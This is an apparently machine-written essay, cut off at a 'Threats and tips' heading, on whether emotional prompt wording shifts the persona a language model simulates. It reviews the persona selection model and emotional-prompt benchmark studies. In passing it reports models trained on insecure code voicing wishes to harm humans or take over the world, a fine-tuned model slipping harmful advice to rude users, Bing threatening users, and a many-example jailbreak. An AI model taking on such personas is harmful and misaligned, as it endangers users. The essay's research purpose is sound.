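# Emotional framing of prompts as a shift in the persona a language model simulates

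## How a language model comes to play a character

Emotional framing is wording that adds feeling, stakes, praise or threat to a prompt without changing the task. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril, my blood pressure drug?" They could add "please hurry, I'm scared", or "you're brilliant at this, you never get it wrong", or "get this wrong and I'll have you shut down". The pharmacology is the same in all four versions, but people who add such words sometimes get different answers. The answers can differ in tone, in the facts they give, or in whether the chatbot suggests asking a pharmacist.

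Emotional wording in a prompt can change how well or how carefully a language model does a task, even when it adds no information about the task. According to the persona-shift account, this happens because the model writes in the voice of some character, or persona, and emotional wording changes which one. For the account to be right, both the character and the behaviour have to change, and the change in character has to cause the change in behaviour. But the behaviour could change for other reasons. The model may represent the same character as feeling something different, which is a change of mood rather than persona, or the extra words may affect the output in a way that involves no character.

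### Predicting text means predicting people

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token throughout an enormous collection of human writing and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The result is called a base model. Pre-training does not ensure that the model answers questions. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would.

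Predicting text well takes more than grammar. A model must have learned something about multiplication to continue a worked example correctly. Similarly, knowing something about a writer helps a model predict what they will write next, because that depends on what they believe and want. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that models infer these beliefs and desires from the text so far, though roughly and unreliably, and that the inferences then shape what the models write.

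His first example is a short story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story called Pat a physicist, a version of GPT-3 had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. (OpenAI had already tuned this version to follow instructions, so it is not a pure base model.) When the story said Pat was seeing the demonstration for the first time, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, then explained why Pat was wrong. The model produced the correct physics both times, so a model can have the relevant knowledge and still give a wrong answer because it is simulating a character who lacks it.

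Andreas also built a small test case, an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 of its articles without labelling the authors. A simple classifier could still identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. Tracking the implied author, the kind of writer the text so far suggests, had made the next statement easier to predict.

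For evidence from a real model, Andreas turned to TruthfulQA, a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans whose questions are ones where the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the model's answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Andreas interprets this as the prompt determining whom the model simulates. That is plausible, but the professor prompt also explicitly stated a wish to give truthful answers, which might have raised the share even without a professor.

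### Reading and changing a model's internal state

The internal state in these experiments is a list of numbers, called activations, that a model computes for every token. Sometimes a single activation is informative. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without star ratings, and found one activation that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. When they held that activation at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match.

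More often, researchers look for a pattern across many activations, which they call a direction or a vector. A common way to find one is to average the activations over texts that show some concept, average them over texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. The projection is a single number for how strongly the current activations point along that direction. For example, if a model has just two activations, 3 and 4, and the direction for "desperate" is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Steering means adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs. Adding it twice in this example changes the activations to 4.2 and 5.6 and raises the projection to 7. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but the arithmetic is the same.

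Measuring a projection shows that a pattern correlates with a concept, and steering shows that the pattern can change behaviour. Neither is enough to show that a frightened or flattering prompt works through that pattern. Better evidence would be that the prompt changes the projection, and that the prompt's effect on the answers shrinks when researchers hold the projection fixed.

### From simulators to the persona selection model

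In the same year as Andreas, the pseudonymous writer janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra, terms that later writers adopted. janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that obey those laws. A student who fails an exam is obeying the laws of physics, but we attribute the failure to the student. Likewise, a poor answer from a model belongs to the character that the prompt set up, and another prompt might set up a better-informed one.

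Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a hidden preamble that describes a character and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues in that character. They argue that the model never settles on one character, so comparing it to an actor who has learned a part is misleading. At any moment many characters fit the text so far, and each new line narrows or shifts the range. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A person who plays fair thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only produces answers that agree with its earlier ones. If the player asks the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

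Shanahan and colleagues also say in passing that the tone of a conversation, along with its subject, helps determine which role the model takes on, a claim the persona-shift account depends on. They had in mind episodes such as one in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and professed love to others. The love triangle is a familiar plot, so the right sort of conversation brings out the role of the rejected lover. However, Shanahan and colleagues give at least as much weight to the range of characters in the training text, and they ran no experiment on tone. They also take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally.

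Their subject was mainly the base model. The chatbots that people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the basic picture still holds after post-training. The three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and Shanahan. They claim that pre-training teaches a model to simulate a great many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters, and both real and fictional AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

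More formally, each post-training example counts as evidence about who the Assistant is, giving more weight to personas that would have given the trained reply and less to those that wouldn't. Marks and colleagues stress that the result is still a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation can shift further. They use this to explain a known way around safety training, in which the prompt contains a long run of examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. Those examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. A threat or a compliment might have a smaller effect of the same kind, though experiments are needed to measure how much.

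This account depends on distinguishing the model from the character it plays. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary, compares the character to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs we can sensibly discuss even though he isn't real. On this view, "the Assistant panicked" can usefully describe how the model represents a character, while leaving open whether the model itself feels or wants anything.

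### The evidence from features and from insecure code

Some of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from models' internal activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks these activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version too, which suggests that post-training keeps most of the earlier concepts. The same features can also be active for both the Assistant and people described in text. Marks and colleagues cite a "panic" feature that is active when Claude 3.5 Haiku is threatened with shutdown and when it processes text about people panicking. Adding features for sycophancy or sarcasm to the activations makes the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic.

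That is good evidence that models represent the Assistant with the same concepts they use for people in stories. It is weaker evidence about persona shifts, because a character who panics under threat may be the same character as before. Marks and colleagues also caution that features left over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, the evidence overstates how much carries over from pre-training.

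The other support for the persona selection model comes from unexpected training results. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues recount, trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed wishes to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. The persona selection model's explanation is that a person who slips security holes into a stranger's program without being asked may be malicious, so training on the code makes the model more likely to simulate a malicious character as well as to write insecure code. A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When the user's prompts in training ask for insecure code, the broad change of character doesn't appear, since writing it is then just following instructions.

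One objection is that this explanation is too easy to give after the fact. Most insecure code is written by careless people, so the theory could also have explained a model that merely became careless. The more deliberate the security holes in the training examples look, the weaker this objection is. It also applies less to a companion result, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving 38 as the number of US states.

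*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives evidence both for and against this picture. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, including 100 in which a helpful character is insulted and then begins to slip harmful advice into friendly replies. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude chats. In further experiments, the Assistant picked up habits more readily from helpful characters, who resembled it, than from dismissive ones, which is roughly what one would expect if some personas are closer to each other than others. But the stories contain no AI, and the researchers think the Assistant's learning from human characters may conflict with the persona selection model. The insult experiment also matters for emotional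 framing, because it shows that an otherwise helpful character can have a rule about how to treat people who insult it. Worse answers to a rude prompt therefore don't prove that the model has switched to a new character.

### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant accounts for, and they don't claim that it accounts for everything. On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask that it could take off. On the operating-system view, the model is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters inside. On the router view, which lies between these two, post-training may build a simple mechanism that selects which persona to run, and its selections can serve a goal that no persona has.

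One example of a router, a mechanism that switches between personas, involves two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Suppose developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob wouldn't be lying, because he doesn't know about them. An angry or pleading prompt could in principle trigger a similar switch. The character would then change because of a trigger learned in post-training, not because the prompt made a different writer more likely.

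The observations Marks and colleagues offer count against the extreme views but settle little else. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a notebook file, much as a base model might. If the model had steady goals of its own behind the character, they ought to show more in such cases. Another test is hard to explain if the model is a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin came up heads and one it strongly dislikes if tails, and had the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the base model stayed near even odds across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words, which the operating-system view can explain only by allowing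 a character's preferences to influence text that isn't its own.

They are unsure how complete their account is, and say that heavier post-training could make models less persona-like. Their impression is that this did not happen during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they offer no measurement.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the Assistant as a privileged persona in a post-trained model, whereas a base model has only passing roles. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that parts of the Assistant remain when a model plays another character. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the five characters studied, including the Assistant. Another feature, which introduces the model's identity as an AI, was active in 47 to 98.9% of samples for the other four. A persona shift may therefore be partial, so a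 graded measure, such as the projection onto the Assistant Axis (the direction that separates the Assistant from the average of other roles), suits the question better than a yes-or-no judgment of whether the character changed.

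## How emotional wording could change the character, and the rival explanations

A frightened question about ibuprofen and lisinopril probably appears in different places from a calm one. People write "please hurry, I'm scared" more often on late-night forums than on a hospital pharmacy's enquiry form, and the strangers who reply on forums know less than pharmacists do. A model trained to predict text may have learned these patterns. According to the persona-shift account, the model uses emotional wording to infer the kind of exchange and who is likely to reply. It then answers with that person's level of skill and caution, even when it could write a better answer.

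Some evidence that models do this comes from code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public programs, wrote buggier code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one error, than when the prompt was clean. This happened even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. The researchers thought confusion from unusual input was unlikely to matter much, because the training data was full of such bugs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that larger models wrote better code overall, but the gap between buggy and clean prompts widened with size. If the bugs only confused the models, one would expect larger models to cope better, so the widening gap suggests imitation.

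However, the same person usually writes both halves of a program. In a chat, the user writes the emotional words and the Assistant writes the answer, so the wording can change the character only if what the model infers about the user changes what it predicts about the Assistant. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing this in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using only the model's activations while it processed the question. The best classifier had an F1 score of about 65%, a measure of how well it sorts truthful answers from untruthful ones. It did no better than chance on the instruction that opened every prompt, and improved as the model processed more of the question.

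Joshi and colleagues infer that the model uses a question's style or false assumptions to judge whether a truthful person is likely to answer it. To check whether the classifier was only detecting topics that Alpaca knew well, they tested it within each of the six largest topics, and it beat chance in five. But some questions on a topic are harder than others, which could also explain a score of 65%. None of these experiments used emotional wording.

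### The weights on each persona

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, describe a model's output as a weighted average over personas. For a list of separate personas, the formula is:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over personas k of P(k | prompt) × P(answer | k, prompt)

P(k | prompt) is the weight on persona k once the model has processed the prompt, and P(answer | k, prompt) is the probability that this persona gives the answer. On the persona-shift account, emotional wording changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the size of the change depends on how much more likely the wording is to appear with one persona than with another. Words that are about equally likely to appear with every persona, as "please" might be, barely change the weights.

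Choi and Li used this idea to make models take on chosen personas. Before each question, they put three example statements, chosen because their probability rose most under the target persona. Llama 2's agreement or disagreement with new statements then matched the persona's 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% after three random examples from the same pool and 65.5% after none. Most of the gain came from having any examples, but choosing the most characteristic ones helped further.

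An invented example shows how much emotional wording might affect accuracy. Suppose the model can simulate only two personas, a careful one who is right 90% of the time and a hasty one who is right 70% of the time. With a plain prompt their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time. The user then adds urgent wording that is twice as likely to come before the hasty persona's answers as before the careful one's. The odds of careful to hasty fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and accuracy falls to 83.3%.

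Strong post-training would reduce this effect. If the weights start at 0.99 and 0.01, the same wording changes the odds from 99:1 to 99:2, and accuracy falls only from 89.8% to 89.6%. To lower accuracy as much as before, the wording would have to be about 17 times as likely to precede the hasty persona as the other one. A single sentence may never be such strong evidence, but several cues can add up. Five independent phrases, each twice as likely to precede the hasty persona, multiply the odds by 32 and lower accuracy to about 85%. A long emotional conversation could therefore shift the character even when a single sentence doesn't.

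Which starting weights are realistic is an empirical question. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, conclude from experiments on three open models that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing fear, anger or another emotion before benchmark questions and usually found only small changes in accuracy. The invented example would also lead us to expect a single sentence to have little effect on a well-trained Assistant. But we would expect the same result if emotional wording didn't affect the persona at all, so small effects alone don't favour either view.

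### Author, traits or mood

A threat such as "get this wrong and I'll have you shut down" could change the implied author, the Assistant's traits or the Assistant's mood. If the threat makes the text resemble science fiction, the implied author may be a novelist, and the model would then write what a novelist would have a threatened machine say. Marks and colleagues distinguish this author from the Assistant. A novelist can plan for a helpful character to become corrupt later in the story, so the story can take a bad turn without any change in the Assistant's own intentions.

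The threat could instead change the Assistant's traits, for example by making it more servile and less willing to admit doubt. Or the Assistant could be the same character, but afraid. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seems to get worse when it does.

In the formula, a new author or new traits change the personas' weights, P(k | prompt), while a new mood changes how the same persona answers, P(answer | k, prompt). This distinction depends on how finely we divide personas. If "the Assistant, frightened" counts as a separate persona, every change of mood is a persona shift by definition. It is reasonable to treat a change as one of traits if it shows up in unrelated tasks and persists after the user withdraws the threat, since a mood should fade.

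*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) gives some evidence that a change of persona differs internally from a change in a single trait. The researchers found directions in a model's activations for three components of empathetic replies, then prompted the model to adopt various personas. The personas substantially changed two of the three components in the replies, but about 97% of the shift in activations, measured by squared length, lay outside all three directions. The remaining 3% is more than chance, since a random shift across thousands of activations would have well under 1% along any three directions, but most of what changed was something other than empathy. If the same is true of emotional prompts, a researcher who measures only a model's warmth or fear could miss most of a persona shift.

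### Explanations that need no new character

Emotional sentences often contain information or permission. "Please hurry" permits a short answer, and "I'm scared" suggests that the asker wants reassurance. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested eleven sentences meant to motivate a model, and some of them include ordinary instructions, such as to take another look. If the instructions explain any improvement, "check your answer before you reply" should help as much as an emotional version of the same request, and an expression of feeling with no instruction should have no effect. If a change in the simulated character also contributes, the emotional version should have an effect beyond that of the instruction.

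Zhao and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by telling GPT-4o, which wrote their emotional sentences, not to alter the facts, numbers or difficulty of the question. The emotional sentences therefore add no information about the task, but they can still suggest what kind of answer the user wants.

Li and colleagues suggest instead that emotional words make the task more salient. They measured how strongly each word in the prompt influenced the output and found that the emotional words gained influence. They think these words strengthen the model's representation of the original prompt. But the measurement can't distinguish this explanation from a persona shift, because words that changed the persona would also influence the output. Neutral emphasis would be a better test. If salience is the cause, repeating the question or putting it in capitals should help about as much as saying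 that a career depends on it. Praise and threats should also move accuracy in the same direction, since both draw attention to the task. If a persona shift is the cause, their effects could differ, because praise and threats could easily suggest different characters.

The wording might instead change only the Assistant's mood. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about what a character feels affect the performance. If only the mood changes, a threat should alter the projection onto an emotion vector such as "afraid" but not measures of the persona. Steering with the emotion vector should produce the same errors without a threat in the prompt, and holding the persona fixed should not prevent them.

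The model may also be representing the situation rather than a character or a feeling, as *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests for Claude Mythos Preview. If so, a flat statement that two minutes remain and every approach has failed should have the same effect as a desperate plea, and despair about something unrelated to the task should have no effect. The persona-shift account predicts the opposite if the plea is typical of exchanges in which people reply hastily and the flat statement is not.

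The most mundane explanation is that any rewording changes the output. In an example from *Personas Are Not People* (2026), researchers had a model simulate the participants in a published study and checked whether six effects, each involving blood pressure and trust, went in the published direction. Five did with one version of the prompts, but none did after the researchers added a single sentence stating the theme. With only six effects, coin flips would match five or more about one time in nine. Still, anyone who had tried only the first version might have concluded that the model had reproduced something about people.

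Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control for rewording, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases did for every model and every set of questions, so naming a persona does more than rewording a prompt. Experiments on emotional wording need a similar control, using neutral sentences of about the same length as the emotional ones. If emotional wording changes the answers only because it perturbs the prompt, the neutral sentences will change them as much, and no emotion will have a consistent effect across phrasings and models.

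### Could any result count against the account?

The persona-shift account seems able to explain any result. If accuracy rises after a threat, a supporter can say the model simulated a careful expert, because people call in experts when the stakes are high. If accuracy falls, the supporter can say the model simulated a panicked novice, because many people panic when threatened. If accuracy doesn't change, the supporter can say post-training kept the model in the Assistant persona.

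The effects of flattery can also be explained after the fact, whether it helps or hurts. The essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* starts from the idea that flattery improves a model's answers only if characters described that way in real text tend to answer correctly. Calling a character smart and honest should help. Giving the character an IQ of 9000 should backfire, because that description belongs in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. On this view, the training text determines the direction of the effect. That constrains the explanation in principle, but hardly anyone checks the training text. People usually see whether the flattery worked and then think of the kind of story that would explain it.

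The formula doesn't help either, because it is a rule of probability that holds however we define the personas. We can invent two personas and a set of weights that reproduce almost any change in accuracy.

Marks and colleagues also allow that a model may simulate a character badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered no, and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the model was trying to combine two conflicting beliefs about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. This might be correct, but it means that even behaviour unlike any plausible person's doesn't refute the idea that the model is simulating a character. They say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message, would count against their view,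 but worse answers after a threat aren't evidence of that kind.

I think the objection defeats most explanations people proposed after seeing a result, but it doesn't show that the account is untestable.

### Predicting, measuring and blocking the shift

Researchers can commit to a persona before they see any answers. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) used patterns found in humans to predict how each personality trait would affect each benchmark, then counted how often the models' results went the predicted way. It also ran every question with and without the induced personality, under identical settings. This rules out differences between the questions as an explanation, but the method used to induce the personality may have had other effects on the model.

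For a threat, one could have a base model continue the threatening prompt many times and ask judges who haven't seen the prompt what sort of person wrote each reply. If they mostly describe a nervous amateur, accuracy should fall, and a rise would count against the persona account. Nervous amateurs also apologise, overlook exceptions and rely on the first rule they remember, so these habits should appear together. A change in accuracy alone would fit salience or added information better.

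The next step is to measure whether the persona changed. One measure is the projection of the model's activations onto the Assistant Axis. This projection falls as the model moves away from its default character. Lu and colleagues found the axis by having three models play 275 roles, and they average the activations over the reply. Averaging over the reply also makes sense for emotional prompts, because activations on the prompt would differ just from the change in wording.

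The axis has limits as a test of the persona-shift account. It runs close to the main dimension along which the roles differ, and roles like "consultant" and "reviewer" lie near the Assistant's end of that dimension, so a shift from the Assistant to a careful expert might hardly register. A change in mood could also be mistaken for a change in persona. In Gemma 2, one of the three models, "calm" was among the traits most similar to the default Assistant, so the same Assistant in a panic might look like a different persona. It would be safer to also measure the direction for the predicted persona and an emotion vector.

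If the projection and the answers change together, the wording may have caused each change separately. Researchers can test this by blocking the shift. Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which keeps the projection within its normal range while the model writes. Suppose a threat lowers both the projection and the accuracy, and capping restores the accuracy. That is good evidence that the shift caused the errors, provided that capping doesn't also improve answers to neutral prompts and an equally large change along an unrelated direction doesn't help. If the errors remain, either they have another cause or the persona changed in a way the axis doesn't capture.

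Capping can't test small shifts, because it does nothing while the projection stays within the normal range, and a single emotional sentence may never push it outside. To test them, researchers would have to set the projection to the value it has for the same question without the emotional sentence, and see whether the difference in the answers disappears.

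## Career stakes, threats and tips on benchmark questions

Measuring or blocking a persona shift only makes sense if emotional wording changes the model's answers. Benchmarks are the easiest place to check this because they are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A researcher can add "this is very important to my career" to every question and count how many more the model gets right. The first results, in 2023, showed very large gains. Later tests with more questions have mostly found changes of a few points at most, in no consistent direction, along with some large drops in two small models.

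### EmotionPrompt

Li and colleagues tested a technique they called EmotionPrompt, which adds one of eleven motivating sentences after a prompt. The best known is "This is very important to my career." Another is "You'd better be sure", and several are pep talks about taking pride in one's work or staying determined. The sentences draw on psychological research into what helps people perform, such as confidence in their own abilities. The researchers tried them on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, using 24 fairly simple language tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

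Both figures depend on choosing the best-scoring emotional sentence. For each set-up, Li and colleagues report the average score across all eleven sentences and the score of the best one. On Instruction Induction, accuracy was 51.65% with the original prompts, 51.98% on average with the emotional sentences and 55.24% with the best one. On BIG-Bench, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, the corresponding scores were 10.16, 10.61 and 11.92.

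The 8% is the average of the best sentence's relative gains in four set-ups. The 115% is the average of a 17% gain over prompts that people had written and a 213% gain over prompts that a program had generated. The generated prompts were so poor that the models scored only 2.39 with them, and the best sentence more than tripled that score to 7.47. Even the average sentence raised it to 5.20, so an emotional sentence may help a bad prompt, but all these scores are close to guessing.

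Choosing the best of eleven sentences after seeing the results produces a gain even if the sentences do nothing. If chance alone moves each score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eleven will beat the original prompt by about 3.2 points on average. The best sentence's lead on Instruction Induction was 3.6 points.

The averages also obscure differences between models. On Instruction Induction, the sentences raised Vicuna's accuracy by an average of 5.6 points but lowered BLOOM's by 3.7 and GPT-4's by 1.8. Overall, three models improved and three got worse.

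The sentence that did best on BIG-Bench combines a mention of the user's career with requests for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the answer. The career sentence alone did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench.

Li and colleagues also ran three models on TruthfulQA, which counts an answer that commits to nothing as truthful, so scores can reflect caution as well as competence. On average, the emotional sentences raised Vicuna's share of truthful answers from 77% to 82% but lowered its share of informative answers from 32% to 5%. With "You'd better be sure", 99% of its answers were truthful and none were informative. The unemotional prompt "Let's think step by step" had exactly the same effect, which is a reason to doubt that emotional wording switched the model to a very cautious character.

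In a separate study, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 open-ended questions and mostly preferred the ones it wrote when the prompt included an emotional sentence. In one of the two exceptions, the answer to the emotional prompt used words like "completely" where the answer to the plain prompt used hedges like "generally".

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, recalculated the gains using the average results instead of those for the best emotional sentences. They got 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% over all the tasks. They then tested six newer models on 750 hand-checked reasoning questions, adding a random emotional sentence to each. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of doing the task. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant. Their test may not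 have been sensitive enough to detect small gains, since asking the same models to think step by step didn't help either.

### EmotionAttack and the "dopamine" explanation

*The Good, The Bad, and Why*, a sequel by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), extended the list to 21 helpful texts and added EmotionAttack, 36 texts meant to make models do worse. Many of these give bad news, such as the death of a friend called Bob. The researchers reported that the helpful texts improved performance by 13.88% on Instruction Induction and 11.76% on a hard subset of BIG-Bench, while the attacks lowered it by 10.13% and 12.30%. Emotional pictures, shown to models that accept images, lowered performance far more, by 53.14% and 37.53%.

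In a method they call EmotionDecode, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all the helpful texts (the lists of numbers that represent the texts inside Llama 2) and converted the average back into text. The result was gibberish beginning "llamadoagne", but adding such strings to a prompt improved the scores of both Llama 2 and GPT-4. They infer that models have a "reward area" and a "punishment area", that emotional texts point to one or the other, and that this resembles the action of dopamine in the brain. This explanation doesn't involve characters. The researchers present it as only one possibility, and they state that models don't have emotions.

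The analogy names the effect more than it explains it, because the only evidence that a text has reached the reward area is a higher score. Some of their other results also fit the analogy badly. Too much happiness lowered performance, some negative emotions raised it, and the arousal level of a text had no clear relation to its effect. On five tasks, emotional pictures raised the average score of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, from 0.48 to 0.56. Adding the career sentence to the pictures lowered the score to 0.46, which is below the baseline and should not happen if both act as rewards.

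The gibberish is also a problem for the persona-shift account. Hardly any human writing contains such strings, so a model can infer little from them about who is likely to write next. The model may represent them much as it represents the sentences they came from, and simulate the same character in response, but nobody has measured that. A simpler explanation is that many additions to a prompt change the score, whatever they mean.

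### Six emotions on six benchmarks

EmotionPrompt's sentences are meant to motivate the model, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested sentences closer to what a worried or angry user might type. GPT-4o wrote a sentence of five to eight words to put before each question, expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The benchmarks covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exams (MedQA), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), common sense (OpenBookQA), social situations (SocialIQA) and a mixture of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The main experiments used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the mathematics experiments also used GPT-OSS. All the models ran at temperature 0, so they always picked the most probable next token.

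Most changes were close to zero. The mathematics results show how close, and what happened when Zhao and colleagues paraphrased the question instead of adding a sentence to it:

| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence first (range over six emotions) | Question paraphrased (range over six emotions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.97% | 94.62–95.42% | 88.36–93.47% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | 92.87–94.90% | 86.96–92.19% |
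| Llama 3.3-70B | 95.00% | 94.62–95.12% | 87.18–93.32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.93% | 93.74–94.15% | 86.66–92.65% |

For three of the models, an emotional sentence at the start changed accuracy by less than half a point, whatever the emotion. But GPT-OSS fell to 92.87% with anger, a loss of about 24 of the test's 1,319 questions. Zhao and colleagues also tried putting the sentence in the middle of the question and at the end, and GPT-OSS scored below its plain result in 17 of the 18 combinations of emotion and position. This looks like a small but real drop, though no particular emotion seems responsible. All 18 comparisons also share a single plain result, so if that score was slightly lucky, every emotion would look harmful.

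Paraphrasing did much more harm. Surprised paraphrases were the worst for every model, lowering scores by 6.6 to 7.8 points. Qwen3, for example, fell from 93.93% to 86.66%. Adding a surprised sentence before the original question lowered Qwen3's score by only 0.2 points, so the emotion can't explain the larger drop. Rewriting a word problem can easily blur a quantity or a condition, which would hurt all four models. A neutral paraphrase would have shown whether rewriting alone caused the losses, but the experiment didn't include one.

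Two further checks used the medical questions. In the first, Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's sentences with "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other five emotions. The stronger versions had slightly larger effects in some cases and smaller ones in others, with at most a mild downward trend.

They also had four graduate students write emotional sentences by hand for 250 questions, 219 of which had usable answers. Qwen3 did about as well with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's. Each question counts for almost half a percentage point, so the comparison would miss a small difference, but GPT-4o's style is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

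Results varied most on SocialIQA, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another, and no emotion was best overall. Zhao and colleagues think emotional context matters more when the task already requires reasoning about people's feelings and intentions. One likely explanation is that the model treats the emotional sentence as part of the story. If the question is how Robin will feel after a party, and "I feel like crying over this mess" comes just before it, a model could take the sentence as a clue about the party and choose a sadder answer. The sentence would then be adding information without changing the character the model simulates. The wrong answers could be used to test this. If sad sentences mostly produce sad mistakes, the models are using the sentence as evidence. If a less perceptive character is answering, the mistakes should be of all kinds.

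### Choosing an emotion for each question

An average near zero can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. To take advantage of these differences, Zhao and colleagues built EmotionRL, a small network that picks one of the six emotions for each question. They first ran every training question with all six emotions and recorded a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. They then trained the network to give each emotion a probability proportional to e^r, where r is that 1 or 0, so an emotion that led to a right answer gets about 2.7 times the probability of one that didn't. If five emotions lead to a right answer and one doesn't, the target is about 18.6% for each of the five and 6.9% for the sixth. If all six succeed or all six fail, every emotion gets the same probability, and the network learns nothing from that question about which to prefer. Most of the mathematics questions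 must be of this kind, since the models get about 95% of them right.

On new questions, EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks tested. The paper calls these gains modest, but also the clearest evidence that the variation between questions is more than noise.

That conclusion needs stronger controls. The average of six emotions is a weak baseline, because using the emotion with the best training score for every question could beat it. Even if the choice depends on the question, emotion may not be what matters. Six neutral sentences would also change the model's answers to some borderline questions, and a network might learn to choose among those just as well.

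### Threats and tips

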